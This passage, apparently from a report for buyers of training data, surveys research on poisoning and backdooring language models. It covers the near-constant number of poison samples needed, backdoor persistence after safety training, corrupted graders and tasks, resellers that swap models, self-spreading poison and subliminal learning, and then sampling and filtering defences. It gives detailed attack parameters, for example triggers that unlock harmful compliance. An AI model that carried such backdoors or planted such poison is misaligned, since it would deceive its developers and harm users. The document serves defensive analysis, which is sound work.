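The attack also worked, though less reliably, when every label was correct. Checking the annotators would then have revealed nothing, as with the patterned Rottweiler pictures. The researchers picked texts that mentioned the name and were favourable, though often only slightly. The error rate was 55.6% with 100 of these texts and 77.6% with 400.

In another experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make a model fail at every kind of task, including summarizing and answering questions, whenever the text contained the name. They spread 756 poisoned examples over different numbers of training tasks. When all the examples were in two tasks, the name lowered the model's scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. When the examples were spread over 36 tasks, the name lowered scores by 43 to 46 points. A contractor who writes examples for only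 one kind of task may therefore do less damage than someone at the vendor who can edit every project.

### A count instead of a percentage

Wan and colleagues' 100 poisoned examples were about 2% of their data. If the attack worked because of that percentage rather than the number of examples, an attacker would need more than 100 to poison a larger dataset.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this in pretraining. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Following normal practice, they trained larger models on more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the normal amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the researchers ran every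 combination three times. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, and this made almost no difference. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the normal training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker might need to poison 0.1% of the training text, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

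This is probably partly because clean text never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken what the model learns about the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any remaining dilution.

The result held for a second behaviour, switching from English to German, in a partly trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and the number of poisoned examples the model had seen still predicted whether the attack succeeded. Putting many poisoned examples in the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour.

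For a data vendor, the fine-tuning experiments are closer to home. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, on ordinary instructions mixed with harmful requests. The example answers refused these requests unless a trigger was present, in which case they complied. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. The curve that the researchers fitted to the results was

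attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*),

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *k* is the number of poisoned examples. It reaches 80% at about 30 poisoned examples when *n* is 1,000 and at about 34 when *n* is 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so the curve is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

They repeated the work on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The German backdoor passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 in total. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model, mattered much more than dataset size. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. Unlocking harmful answers took more examples than it had with Llama, and the researchers could not tell why, because OpenAI does not publish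 how the service trains its models.

None of these experiments involved a real vendor. Souly and colleagues say that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors and that attackers could infiltrate them. They add that how practical such infiltration would be is less well studied than how practical it is to poison the web.

### What a fixed count means for one vendor

Suppose the cooking-assistant company trains on a million example answers and deliberately buys only 1% of them, or 10,000, from one vendor.

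| What the attack needs | Poisoned examples | Share of the vendor's 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examples | 100 | 1% |
| 250 examples | 250 | 2.5% |
| 0.5% of all the data | 5,000 | 50% |
| 2% of all the data | 20,000 | More than the vendor supplies |

The 1% limit is a strong defence if the attack's success depends on the percentage of examples that are poisoned, but close to useless if it depends on the number. In that case, the company would need more than 10,000 vendors to keep each one below 100 examples. The attack wouldn't take many people either. If 200 contractors wrote 50 answers each, two of them could supply 100 poisoned answers, although they would have to poison everything they wrote.

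The figure of 250 comes from pretraining and one very simple behaviour, so it is not a threshold for instruction data. The fine-tuning attacks worked with fewer. Harder behaviours may take more.

The number of poisoned examples is also a poor guide when the attack has no trigger. An attacker who wants the assistant to recommend one brand of butter in every recipe has to outweigh all the clean recipes, so the poisoned share of the data probably matters, as it seems to for preference data.

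The company can still improve its chance of finding the poison by sampling each delivery separately, because the poison is concentrated in one. If 100 of the vendor's 10,000 answers are bad, a random sample of 100 from that delivery has a 63% chance of including at least one bad answer. A random sample of 100 from the full dataset of one million has a 1% chance.

### How long a backdoor survives

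A developer rarely stops training after one purchase, and later training on clean data can gradually remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that the German backdoor faded slowly when they continued pretraining on clean text. How fast it faded depended on how they had spread the poison, although every version worked almost perfectly at first. In the Llama experiments, when all the poison came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

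Training directly against the planted behaviour was much faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. But a developer has to know what the backdoor does before writing such examples.

The best-known evidence that backdoors can last is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned backdoors into a Claude model and then put it through safety training. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, may even have made the models better at recognizing their triggers. Training on example answers did the most to remove the backdoors, especially in smaller models.

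Newer experiments track whether backdoors survive the training of agents, which are models that use tools and run commands. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) started with three coding models whose backdoors worked every time. Fine-tuning on clean examples cut the success rate to between 7% and 20%. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks then left it almost unchanged, though in one test it rose from 6% to 12%. If this pattern is general, poison in the last set of example answers is more dangerous than poison in an earlier set, because only reinforcement learning comes after it.

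Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can make a backdoor more durable. They trained one of the models further before handing it over, which raised the backdoor's final success rate from 20% to 76%. This required control of the model, which a company that sells only data does not have.

Poison added in pretraining can also survive into a finished agent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set and then put the models through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. With a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, and the smallest (600 million) did so on 13.1%. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, even the largest model did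 so on only 10.5%.

The poison in that experiment was about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 with the rare trigger, the agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, again counting 32 attempts at each. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to produce gibberish. The two results are compatible, because it is harder to make an agent run a specific command after three further stages of training, but they show that 250 documents are not enough for every attack.

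Hu and colleagues describe post-training data as "usually privately curated and safe". "Privately curated" is fair, but the breaches at Mercor and Fireworks make it hard to assume the data is safe.

A developer can also try to overwrite a backdoor it knows nothing about. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted a second, known backdoor in a model that already had one, then trained the model to ignore the new trigger. Across 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed nearly all the rest. After the first step, the old trigger sometimes set off the new behaviour. When the model had up to four original backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them. The experiments used a single model with 8 billion parameters, and traces of the old trigger remained visible inside it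 even after the bad behaviour was gone.

So *Sleeper Agents* was right that ordinary safety training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, but the later work gives little reason to think backdoors are permanent. Whether a backdoor survives depends largely on how the attacker planted it and how much clean fine-tuning follows.

### Data that improves a benchmark score

Poisoned data has no effect unless a developer trains on it, and *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* describes a way to encourage developers to do so. A BenchDoor dataset plants a backdoor and also raises the model's score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. The researchers fine-tuned two small open models on three tasks, with five arrangements of who controlled which data. The score rose in all 30 combinations, and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of new inputs that contained the trigger. The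 poisoned share ranged from 2% to 10%.

In the setup most like buying a dataset, only the training data was poisoned, not the benchmark. Scores rose by 2 to 37 points. One dataset was meant to stop chatbots from refusing harmless requests, and it generally did. But it also taught them to refuse harmless requests for help with certain health topics, which they did at least 92% of the time.

The gains presumably came from the other 90% to 98% of the data, which was ordinary good work. The researchers compared the trained models with models that had not seen the dataset, so the dataset would still show a gain if the poison left most of the benefit intact. A poisoned batch would therefore pass a common quality test, in which developers train with and without a purchased batch and compare the results. The Chinese developers who use this test would see a better model and keep the batch.

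In another setup, the attacker wrote both the training data and the benchmark, and built the same shortcut to the right answers into each. Scores reached 99% to 100% on two of the three tasks. A developer that buys training data and a benchmark from the same vendor runs this risk, much as Juniper's customers did with their altered self-test.

The researchers ran each combination only once and did not measure whether real developers would adopt such data. A higher score is a selling point, but developers also consider a vendor's price and reputation.

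### Corrupted graders

Reinforcement learning gives a supplier less direct control than example answers do, because the model learns from its own attempts, but small changes to the scores can still have a large effect. Suppose the cooking assistant makes eight attempts at a menu for a guest with a nut allergy. All eight are equally good, but two name a certain brand of dairy-free spread, and a corrupted grader adds 0.01 to their scores. Those two now score 0.0075 above the average of all eight, and the other six score 0.0025 below it.

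Group relative policy optimization, a common training method, magnifies these small differences by dividing each one by the standard deviation of the eight scores, a measure of how widely they are spread. Here the standard deviation is about 0.0043, so the lead becomes 1.73 and the shortfall 0.58. A bonus of 0.5 would have produced the same two numbers.

The bonus matters less when the attempts also differ in quality. But attempts often score close together when a model is already good at a task. Rubrics in Mercor's benchmark have an average of 29 criteria. In a rubric of that length with equal weights, one corrupted criterion is worth about 3% of the score. Whenever the attempts tie on the other 28, the corrupted criterion alone determines which of them the model learns to repeat.

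A grader can't reward praise for a brand that no attempt mentions, so an attacker benefits from controlling the tasks as well. In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues tested this combination on Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The official aim of the training was to shorten answers, but the hidden aim was to give the model a positive bias toward either turkeys or the United Kingdom. One part of the grader rewarded brevity and another rewarded praise for the target, while some of the 500 prompts encouraged the model to mention the target.

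The attack succeeded when a quarter of the prompts were of this kind. The standard for success was modest. The model had to choose the target in at least 40% of comparisons with an alternative, up from about 20%, or name it as its favourite at least 20% of the time. A version that used example answers, none of which openly mentioned the target, needed them to make up 75% of the data.

These shares are far larger than those in the backdoor experiments, which fits the idea that behaviour without a trigger has to compete with everything else the model learns. But a quarter of 500 prompts is only 125, and Draganov and colleagues did not test the same number in a larger set, so their result doesn't show how much the effect depends on the number of poisoned prompts rather than their share. The attacks also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by 10 to 15 points,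 which a customer would probably notice.

Draganov and colleagues had in mind an employee of the developer or a misaligned model working there, not a vendor. A vendor that runs the grader on its own computers would have similar control over the scores. A vendor that delivers a written rubric has less control because the customer can read every criterion.

### Corrupted tasks with an honest grader

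Checking the grader is not enough if someone else wrote the tasks. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) attacked training in which a simple program marks answers to mathematics, science and coding problems. They added 200 poisoned tasks to sets of roughly 8,000 to 13,000 and left the program unchanged. Each poisoned task attached a harmful request to an ordinary problem so that attempts that refused the request also tended to leave the problem unsolved. Because the program correctly gave no credit for missing answers, the training taught the model to stop refusing.

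Across five models and three subjects, the trained models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 76% of requests with the trigger. They improved at the ordinary problems about as much as models trained on clean tasks. The number of poisoned tasks again seemed to matter more than their share of the dataset, at least for the sizes tested.

Guo and colleagues compared this with planting a backdoor through poisoned example answers, which took only about 50 examples to achieve a similar effect. The backdoor from reinforcement learning needed more poisoned data, but it worked 82% of the time on kinds of harmful tasks that were not in the training data, against 39% for a backdoor planted with 200 example answers. It also did less damage to the model's behaviour when the trigger was absent, so ordinary safety tests would be less likely to expose it.

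A buyer could catch this attack by reading a random sample of the tasks. The trigger is a long set of instructions, and every poisoned task contains a harmful request that doesn't belong in a mathematics problem, so a reader would easily recognize one. If 2% of the tasks are poisoned, a person who reads 100 at random has an 87% chance of seeing at least one. A developer that only runs the grader's code and watches the scores would miss the attack.

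### Corrupted training partners

Some developers also train a system by having it practise against agents that somebody else built. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes how such an agent can plant a backdoor through its behaviour alone, without access to the other system's parameters, observations or rewards. During normal interactions, it acts so that the other system is rewarded for bad habits. With 3% of the training data corrupted, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at its peak and cut the victim's performance by 80%.

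The simulated help desks that vendors sell to chatbot developers may be open to something similar. If a simulated caller can end a conversation by declaring the problem solved, and the grader counts the problems declared solved, then whoever designed the caller influences what the chatbot learns. Auditing the grader would not reveal this influence, because the grader would be counting correctly.

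## Synthetic data: trusting another company's model

When a contractor pastes in answers from a chatbot, the customer unknowingly trains on a model's text. Many customers also buy such text on purpose, because a model can write an answer in seconds for about a cent. They depend on the company that built the model, the company that runs it and anyone who passes its answers along.

### How a model writes a dataset

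The best-known early example is Alpaca, which researchers at Stanford University released in March 2023. They started with 175 tasks and answers written by people. A program put a few of these into a prompt and asked an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to write and answer similar tasks. The program sent its prompts through an API (application programming interface), which lets software send text to another company's model and receive the reply. The program discarded new tasks that closely resembled existing ones and continued until it had 52,000 examples, which cost less than $500 in total. The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on the examples, and it learned to follow instructions.

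Alpaca's makers called the model through OpenAI's own API, so they had good reason to think they knew which model had answered. But they relied on OpenAI's account of what that model was and how OpenAI had trained it.

Training a student on a teacher's answers is a form of distillation, and developers now use synthetic data in almost every stage of training. Unlike Alpaca's makers, they seldom let the teacher invent all the questions. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists three common sources of questions: public instruction datasets, real users, and paid workers. Strong models are in demand as teachers. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), Anthropic has reported large campaigns in which people used many accounts to copy its models' reasoning, coding and tool use.

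A customer can generate synthetic data in-house or buy a finished file from a vendor. The vendor may have called the model directly, through a gateway that offers many companies' models at one address, or through a reseller, and the file looks much the same in each case.

Suppose the cooking-assistant company buys 52,000 synthetic answers. Someone may have poisoned the teacher model before it generated them. The company that operates the teacher may change its answers, for instance with an instruction that customers can't see. A reseller may use a different model from the one it advertises. Or the teacher's owner may spoil the answers so that they make poor training data. The strongest evidence from outside the laboratory concerns resellers.

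### Resellers that substitute another model

OpenAI does not offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, and the prices of the best models deter some users elsewhere, so resellers offer access in such places. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls shadow APIs, resale services that do not document where their answers come from. It identifies 17, which were used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not properly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17.

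The researchers then tested 24 endpoints at three popular services, where each endpoint is one model offered by one service. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through the resellers. The researchers also fingerprinted the endpoints by sending chosen questions and comparing the replies with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed this check, and another three gave replies that differed substantially from the official model's.

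A failed fingerprint check is good reason to suspect a swap, but Zhang and colleagues note that it is not proof. The three services may differ from the other fourteen, and the study examined their use in research, not in the data trade. But a data vendor in a country where OpenAI does not sell has the same reason to use a reseller as a researcher there, and the vendor's customers may never learn about it.

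The likely motive is money, because a reseller can charge for an expensive model and run a cheap one. The customer then gets weaker data from an unknown model. A reseller could also deliberately poison the data by running a backdoored model, but this is hypothetical.

Newer audits catch complete swaps reliably. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, including some that the model consistently gets wrong. The auditor sends the same questions to the official API and the reseller and compares the answers. The test detected all 155 substitutions tried and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself.

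A reseller that swaps only some of the answers is harder to catch, because no single response reveals the swap and honest services also differ in their settings. The test in *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each response would be if the advertised model had written it, then looks for too many very surprising ones. With 200 requests, a competing approach that made the same allowance for honest differences could not detect a reseller that swapped 10% of its answers. In a dataset the size of Alpaca, 10% would be 5,200 answers from the wrong model.

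Resellers can also prepare for an audit. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to fool a fingerprint check. An audit also tests a service only as it runs today, so it can't show which model a vendor used to generate a file last spring.

### Answers spoiled to stop copying

Developers lose part of their advantage when others can copy their models cheaply, so researchers have looked for ways to write answers that help readers but harm students. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) states the aim as two conditions:

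teacher's accuracy before the change − teacher's accuracy after it ≤ *ε*

accuracy of a student trained on the original answers − accuracy of one trained on the altered answers > *δ*

Here *ε* is small and *δ* is large. *DOGe* (2025) sets the same two goals.

Both conditions can hold because a reader will accept many wordings of the same reasoning. The method in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how the teacher picks its next word, favouring words that should make a student worse. Trace rewriting alters the reasoning after the teacher has written it. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* describes a 2020 defence that gives wrong answers to queries unlike those the model was built for. Some of the artificial questions people write to build a dataset could be queries of that kind.

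Cleaning a model's answers before training on them may not help. In *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), researchers altered the style of a teacher model's solutions to school mathematics problems, then ran them through a program that replaces words and reorders sentences. Student models trained on the reworded solutions still did badly.

These experiments show only that a provider could spoil its answers. Some providers openly take milder steps, such as hiding word probabilities and showing only a summary of a model's reasoning. Customers also look for the kind of damage found in the experiments. If a batch makes a student model worse at mathematics, the customer will see this by comparing training with and without the batch. Providers commonly forbid using a model's answers to build a competitor, and a customer that broke this rule would be in a poor position to complain.

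### Why ordinary poison fades, and how it can spread

Liang and colleagues found that ordinary poison mostly does not pass from a poisoned teacher model to the students trained on its output. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters on datasets of 4,000 or 5,000 examples, of which 2% were poisoned. Each model then answered clean questions from the same source, and the researchers measured the infection rate, the share of its answers that contained the planted content.

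Even backdoors that worked on almost every input containing the trigger appeared in at most 0.45% of the new answers. Three attacks without triggers tried to make the model praise a politician, misstate a mathematical constant and recommend a particular company. Their infection rates were between 0.02% and 1.1%.

A poisoned model misbehaves only when a question is about a poisoned topic, and few questions are. The researchers examined about 4.3 million queries in three public datasets and found that at most 0.24% concerned the poisoned topics. Poisoning the teacher more heavily would not help the attacker much, because the teacher would only misbehave more reliably on the same rare questions.

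That reassurance depends on who chooses the questions. The experiment used broad questions that the attacker did not control. But the cooking-assistant company asks only about food, so a teacher that promotes one brand of butter would have constant opportunities to do so. Alpaca's method gives the teacher more influence, because the teacher writes the questions too. A low percentage can also amount to enough examples to be useful to an attacker. In a dataset the size of Alpaca, 0.24% is 125 answers, all biased in the same direction, and attackers in earlier experiments planted backdoors with 100 or fewer poisoned examples.

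Liang and colleagues then designed poison that does spread. Their Virus Infection Attack hides the planted text inside ordinary answers on unrelated subjects rather than in separate examples. The model learns to insert the text into its answers to almost any question, so even clean questions produce it and it enters the next dataset. With the same 2% of poison, the infection rate for backdoors rose to between 22% and 67%, and one attack without a trigger reached 88%. Student models trained on the new data became about as compromised as their teachers.

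Spreading makes the backdoors less reliable in the teacher. Backdoors that had worked nearly every time now worked between 18.5% and 64% of the time, although using half the poison in the ordinary way restored them. The attack is also easy to notice in the teacher's answers. If 22% of them contain the planted text, a random sample of 20 has a 95% chance of including at least two that do, and a reader who sees the same odd remark in answers about tax and about poetry will be suspicious. The original poisoned dataset is harder to check. A filter that looks for abrupt changes in the text's predictability caught 87% of crudely inserted passages but only 29% of the best-hidden ones, and it wrongly flagged about 14% of clean examples.

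### Subliminal learning

A company that operates a model can change the model's answers without retraining it. It usually does this with a system prompt, an instruction placed before every user's message, which customers often can't see. Operators write system prompts for ordinary reasons, such as setting the model's tone. An operator could also use one to influence the models that customers train on the model's answers. This attack is hypothetical, but laboratory experiments suggest that customers might not notice it.

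Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model in its system prompt that it loved owls, then asked it to continue short lists of random numbers. They kept only replies made up of numbers in the right format, so nothing about owls remained. Then, without the owl prompt, they fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same original model, on those replies. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the owl much more often than it had before fine-tuning.

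The strength of the effect varies. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) with Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Wolves appeared in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals before training, and in 50.4% after training on 10,000 lists from a teacher model told to love wolves.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that the original study also tested simpler explanations. Shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the effect, so the student was not just responding to how often each number appeared. Other language models that judged the lists could not identify the animal, and neither could a model that read the lists in its prompt instead of training on them.

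The study, published in Nature in April 2026, also used teacher models with much worse traits than a fondness for owls. Live Science took its headline, *"The best solution is to murder him in his sleep"*, from one student model's advice. The training data contained no references to violence.

The effect generally does not occur when teacher and student come from different base models. For example, number lists from a GPT teacher do not pass on its preference for a favourite animal to a Qwen student. Ordinary prose can carry some attitudes between unrelated models even after filtering, but number lists rarely do.

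### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about this dependence. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical parameters, and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, whatever the inputs, its step cannot point away from the teacher's.

A model with two parameters and one output shows why. The output rises by 3 for each unit added to the first parameter and by 1 for each unit added to the second. Training raises the teacher's first parameter by 1 and lowers its second by 2, so its output rises by 3 − 2 = 1. The student's training reveals only that its own output is 1 too low. It changes each parameter in proportion to that parameter's effect on the output, so it moves the first by 3 and the second by 1, in suitably small units. To see how far the student has followed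 the teacher, multiply their changes parameter by parameter and add the results:

3 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 1.

The total is positive, even though the second parameter moved the wrong way. In general, let *J* be the table of how strongly each output responds to each parameter, and let *Δ* be the teacher's change. The student's step is then proportional to *J*ᵀ*JΔ*, and its overlap with the teacher's change is

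*Δ*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*JΔ* = |*JΔ*|².

A square can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs that the student imitates.

A student with a different starting point might have an output that falls by 1 for each unit increase in the first parameter and rises by 2 for each unit increase in the second. To raise its output, it moves the parameters by −1 and 2. The overlap is (−1) × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −5, so this student imitates the teacher's output by moving its parameters in the opposite direction from the teacher's.

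The theorem covers only the student's first training step, according to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), and real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examined later steps by repeating an experiment from the original study. The experiment used a small network with ten outputs for the ten digits and three meaningless outputs. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits. The student, which had the same starting point, saw only random noise and learned to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs. It then read 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

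The overlap between what the student was learning and digit reading was tiny, but it was positive on 78% of the steps. When the researchers removed the overlapping part from every step, the student still matched the meaningless outputs, but its accuracy on digits fell to about 10%. So the student had learned to read digits through the combined effect of a few hundred small updates in the same direction.

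### Two explanations from 2026

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain the effect in language models as a sum of small correlations. For a question *p*, a reply *r* and a system prompt *s*, they calculate

log Pr(*r* | *s*, *p*) − log Pr(*r* | *p*),

which is positive if the system prompt makes the reply more probable. An instruction to love owls hardly changes the probability of any list of numbers. But the teacher wrote its lists under that instruction, so their scores are positive on average. Suppose the average score is 0.01, which corresponds to a list being about 1% more probable. The scores of 10,000 lists then add up to 100, so the dataset as a whole is *e*^100, or about 10^43, times more probable with the instruction than without it. Training raises the probability of the whole dataset, and one way to do this is to make the student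 behave as if it had the instruction. Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture by one of the paper's authors, treat each example as an arrow that points very slightly towards owls, so that thousands together move the model a long way.

The same reasoning applies to text that no biased teacher wrote. Aden-Ali and colleagues scored the pairs in an ordinary preference dataset and trained students on only the highest-scoring ones, without changing the text. With one selection, students answered in Spanish, although the data contained no Spanish. Other selections gave them a favourite animal or the persona of an evil ruler, and the effects also appeared in different families of models. A vendor could therefore influence a customer's model by choosing which honest judgments to deliver. A reviewer who rejects every reply that mentions margarine does something similar, but a careful reader could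 work out what those rejected replies had in common.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the cause inside the models. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when researchers add it to the model's internal activity. They found that a system prompt about loving cats acts much like one such vector. When they cancelled the vector in the teacher but kept the prompt, the number lists the teacher wrote lost nearly all their effect on students. When they removed the prompt and added the vector, the effect returned. Training on the lists gave the student a closely matching vector, and cancelling that vector removed more than half of the student's preference for cats.

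This would explain why number lists don't work between different models. Adding the vector makes a model favour cats, but it also slightly changes how the model writes about everything else, in ways peculiar to that model. Filters remove the mentions of cats but leave these peculiarities. A copy of the same model can reproduce them by learning the vector, and so acquires the preference too. In an unrelated model, a preference for cats has different side effects. The account also predicts which traits will spread. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals on Qwen. A steering vector could not make the model favour four of them, and preferences for those four did not pass through number lists either.

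Hadley and Gultepe agree that the side effects are close to random. Adding random noise to the parameters of the model that served as both teacher and student made the effect 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another. But when a system prompt had biased the teacher, they could not find the matching vector in the student. The two teams derived their vectors differently and ran their main tests on different models, which may explain some of the disagreement.

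### How much data it takes

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computation by freezing the model's own parameters and training a small add-on. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the student's system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt used in its training.

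Training all the parameters on up to a million number lists has since produced subliminal learning, so the earlier conclusion that it is an artefact of LoRA goes too far. But the effect is fragile, and a large developer that mixes a purchased batch with many other sources may never see it. Results differ even within the same family of models. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe got student models based on it to name the target animal almost every time.

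Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, tested how much data it takes for the effect to begin. They trained a copy of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to agree with users' false statements. They then had it generate lists of numbers and fine-tuned other copies on between 100 and 8,000 of those lists. At about 250 lists, the rate at which these other copies agreed with false statements jumped to about 94%, and more lists changed it little.

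If such jumps are common, a customer that tests a small part of a delivery could find nothing wrong and then get a badly changed model after training on all of it. But the evidence is thin, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and a text-similarity program did the judging. The match with the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments is probably a coincidence, since the poison, the models and the behaviour were all different.

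Testing for one suspected trait may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models often acquire a trait related to the teacher's, such as a preference for a similar colour, instead of the same trait.

### What a buyer must know about the teacher

The buyer needs to know the teacher's exact version and which base model it came from, because a hidden trait passes most easily between related models. The teacher and student are related when a developer generates data with its own earlier models, or when a company fine-tunes Qwen on text from a vendor that also used a version of Qwen. A customer whose model is unrelated to the teacher faces little risk from lists of numbers, but selected preference data could still affect the model.

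The buyer also needs to know which system prompt the operator used, who wrote the questions, which service delivered the answers and what the vendor threw away. Little of this can be learned from reading the text. A careful reader may notice the same remark in answers about tax and poetry, but a list of numbers from a teacher model told to love owls looks like any other. Detecting a 1% difference in the list's probability requires the teacher's own probabilities and a correct guess at the hidden instruction, and the buyer of a finished file usually has neither. A vendor that went through a reseller may not have them either, so someone has to record which model wrote the text, and under what instructions, when the text is generated.

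## Finding poison before training and its effects afterwards

A customer that doesn't know who or what wrote its data can still read some of it before training. The rarer the poison is, the more the customer has to read to find it. Suppose the cooking-assistant company has a million example answers and 250 of them are poisoned, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments.

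### Reading a random sample

If *k* of *N* answers are bad and a reviewer reads *n* answers at random, the chance of meeting at least one bad answer is about

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*n*.

For a sample of 1,000 this comes to 22%, so the reviewer would most likely see nothing wrong. To reach 95%, the company needs a sample of

*n* = log(0.05) / log(1 − *k*/*N*),

or about 12,000 answers. A quick approximation is 3*N*/*k*. At two minutes per answer, the work would take one reviewer ten 40-hour weeks.

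A sample of 12,000 answers contains three bad ones on average. A reviewer who recognizes only one bad answer in five has to read about 60,000 answers to have the same chance of finding one as a reviewer who reads 12,000 and recognizes every bad answer. A reviewer who also flags 1% of the good answers will raise about 120 false alarms in a sample of 12,000.

If all 250 bad answers came in one vendor's delivery of 10,000, a sample of about 120 from that delivery would probably include at least one. But a company that has 100 such vendors and suspects none of them would have to read 120 answers from each, or 12,000 in total. Sampling, like gold questions, exposes a careless vendor much more easily than it exposes a few deliberate changes.

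### Filters that read everything

A program can check all one million answers. A word-frequency filter compares how often each word appears in the purchased data and in a reference dataset, then flags examples that contain words with unusually high ratios. If 250 answers mention an invented village that the reference data never mentions, the filter will flag those answers. Another kind of filter uses a language model to judge each example.

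In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) measured how well both filters catch attacks that other researchers had designed. In some tests, the filter had no details of the attack. In others, the judge received a description of the attack and the word filter received a matching clean dataset, which is far more help than a real buyer would have.

| Data | Help given to the filter | Word-frequency filter | Model as judge |
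|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a rare trigger word | None | Caught 100%, no false alarms | Caught 100%, 6% false alarms |
| Facts about Hitler that lead a model to adopt his persona | Full | Caught 100%, no false alarms | Caught 100%, 0.07% false alarms |
| Answers about one country's dishes that change a model's behaviour | Full | Caught none, no false alarms | Caught 100%, no false alarms |
| Clean data | None | 3.6% false alarms | 7.8% false alarms |

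The word filter probably missed the answers about food because their words were ordinary. The judge did better, but with a 6% false-alarm rate on a million answers, it would flag about 60,000 good answers along with the 250 bad ones. The company could discard them all, but if the judge flags answers because they cover a particular subject, this would strip that subject from the training data. Some of the judge's false alarms in the trigger-word test were answers that were objectionable for other reasons.

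Clustering and spectral filters look for examples that resemble one another in a way the rest do not. A model first turns each example into a representation, a list of numbers that reflects its content. A clustering filter sorts these lists into groups and flags small, tight groups as suspect. A spectral filter finds the direction in which the lists vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest along it. Both filters suit backdoors that give every poisoned example the same unusual feature.

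The spectral method has trouble when poison is rare. If a share *ε* of the examples is poisoned and lies *d* standard deviations away from the rest, the poison adds

*ε*(1 − *ε*)*d*²

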